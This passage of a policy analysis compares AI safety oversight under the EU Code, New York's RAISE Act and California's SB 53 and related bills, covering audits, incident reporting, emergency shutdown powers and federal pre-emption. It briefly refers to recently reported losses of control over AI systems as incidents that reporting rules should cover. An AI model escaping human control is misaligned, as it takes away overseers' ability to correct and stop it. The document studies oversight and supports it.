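In the EU, the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the Code. A signatory that neglected Measure 3.5 could therefore argue that it had assessed its model's risks adequately in some other way. That argument would be hard to defend if the company had no information about how people used the model. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

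After a hearing, New York's office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement, which includes a list of its owners, or to correct false information in it. This is the only penalty the office can impose itself. The Act has no daily penalty for leaving a dangerous model untested.

### Whether an auditor would examine monitoring

A fine is useful only if someone discovers the failure. Illinois's yearly audits could help with this from 2028. If a company's framework commits it to a hacking test every quarter, the auditor can ask for four sets of results. But if the framework requires no testing after release, the company can pass the audit without having checked the model since then.

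An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks on AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

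The California State Assembly described two levels of checking in its analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of SB 813. Ordinary auditors would apply minimum legal standards, while verification organisations would judge whether a company went substantially beyond them. The second check would suit monitoring better because SB 53 has no minimum standard for monitoring that an auditor could apply.

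The two laws will take time to have any effect. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the application rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete the groundwork for the auditor register by 1 December 2027. As the governor's office describes them, the laws set up a system of qualified checkers but don't require frontier developers to use them.

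No auditor currently has to examine a frontier developer's monitoring. The Code gives independent evaluators access to released models, but they test the models and don't check whether the company's monitoring is adequate. In the EU, the AI Office is responsible for checking that.

### The recommendations Newsom released in November

The executive order also raised the possibility of California going further by stationing verification organisations inside the laboratories, having outsiders verify companies' frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and extending the definition of critical safety incidents to include the recently reported losses of control.

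The Government Operations Agency answered in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November. Its recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

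California would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

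This would remedy the main weakness of SB 53, because a developer could no longer avoid reassessment by leaving it out of its framework. Its effect would depend on what "continuous" meant. A verifier that tested the model every month with the best public scaffolds would probably discover, soon after the agent framework appeared, that the flaw-explaining model had passed its limit. A verifier that only reread the company's own test results once a year could miss it.

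The accounts differ on who would have these duties. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. The difference matters for a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, which currently needs no framework. A start-up that fine-tunes a small model to summarise contracts shouldn't need an on-site safety inspector, so the legislature ought to base the duties on how dangerous a company's model is rather than apply them to every company.

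Companies that pay their auditors may influence the results. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Under the recommendations, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

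It is safer for the state to assign auditors than for companies to choose them, because an auditor has less reason to please a company that can't drop it. But few people know how to test a frontier model, and an official might assign a team that doesn't. A proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Companies would pay a larger surcharge for a more thorough audit, so it would be wiser to base the surcharge on revenue.

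Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. In the earlier waterworks example, a developer that discovered the incident on 8 March would have to report it by 10 March instead of 23 March.

Companies can manage the shorter deadline if they may send an incomplete report first, as the Code allows. The wider definition matters more, because shortening the deadline has no effect on events that companies don't have to report. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that covers the recent incidents, so a bill that left out the break-in at Hugging Face would not meet his request.

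**Emergency shutdown.** Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models. State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but that the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

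Companies may fear shutdowns over minor weaknesses, which was Anthropic's complaint about the federal order on Claude Fable 5. Requiring officials to have compelling evidence and use the least restrictive measure addresses much of this concern. For example, they could order a developer to disable one tool instead of the whole model. But a shutdown order would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded. Officials must also learn of the danger in time to act, which depends on monitoring and reporting.

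The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. These proposals mainly concern what companies do before release, though the disclosure would show the state how heavily a company relies on its own models. Another proposal would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom may know that a company has skipped its tests.

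### The Carnegie proposals

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's 10 November report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is mostly about making the existing Californian law work. Ziosi and colleagues discuss which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

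More detailed frameworks could improve reassessment without a new statute. If California expected each framework to name the events that trigger a new test, the Attorney General could penalise a company that failed to retest after one of them. Sorting incident reports by urgency would weaken the argument that a wider definition of a reportable incident would overwhelm Cal OES.

Ziosi and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but under SB 53 Cal OES mostly receives documents that the companies prepare. Verification needs either a power to inspect, like the AI Office's, or independent testers with access to the model. The recommendations Newsom released are stronger than SB 53 on this point.

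Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Cal OES, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. Their arguments may still be right, but legislators should also hear from people without such ties. The American Enterprise Institute, which prefers disclosure to prescriptive rules, would presumably object more to detailed state standards than to better use of SB 53.

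### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

These state rules depend on the states keeping their power to regulate AI. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for national AI standards and instructing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Developers must keep complying unless a court suspends the law or strikes it down.

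Congress could override the state laws, a step known as pre-emption, but the November 2026 elections have made this harder. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if all 44 other senators supported pre-emption, at least 16 Democrats would have to join them. Those Democrats would probably want federal safety duties in return.

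The president could veto new federal duties, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override the veto. Wiblin, who advocates stronger regulation, sees signs that majorities of this size might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress, but he acknowledges that the evidence is unclear. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan nationally or to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

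If federal duties replaced the state ones, a federal body would have to check the reports. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a body with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear it could lead the centre to soften its findings.

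New York's office may let developers meet the RAISE Act's incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report, and the state could penalise a breach of the federal standard as a breach of the RAISE Act.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and leaves the state laws in place. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody could fine a company for breaking a promise in the accord to have an auditor check its released models, but if the company broke the same promise in its Californian framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.
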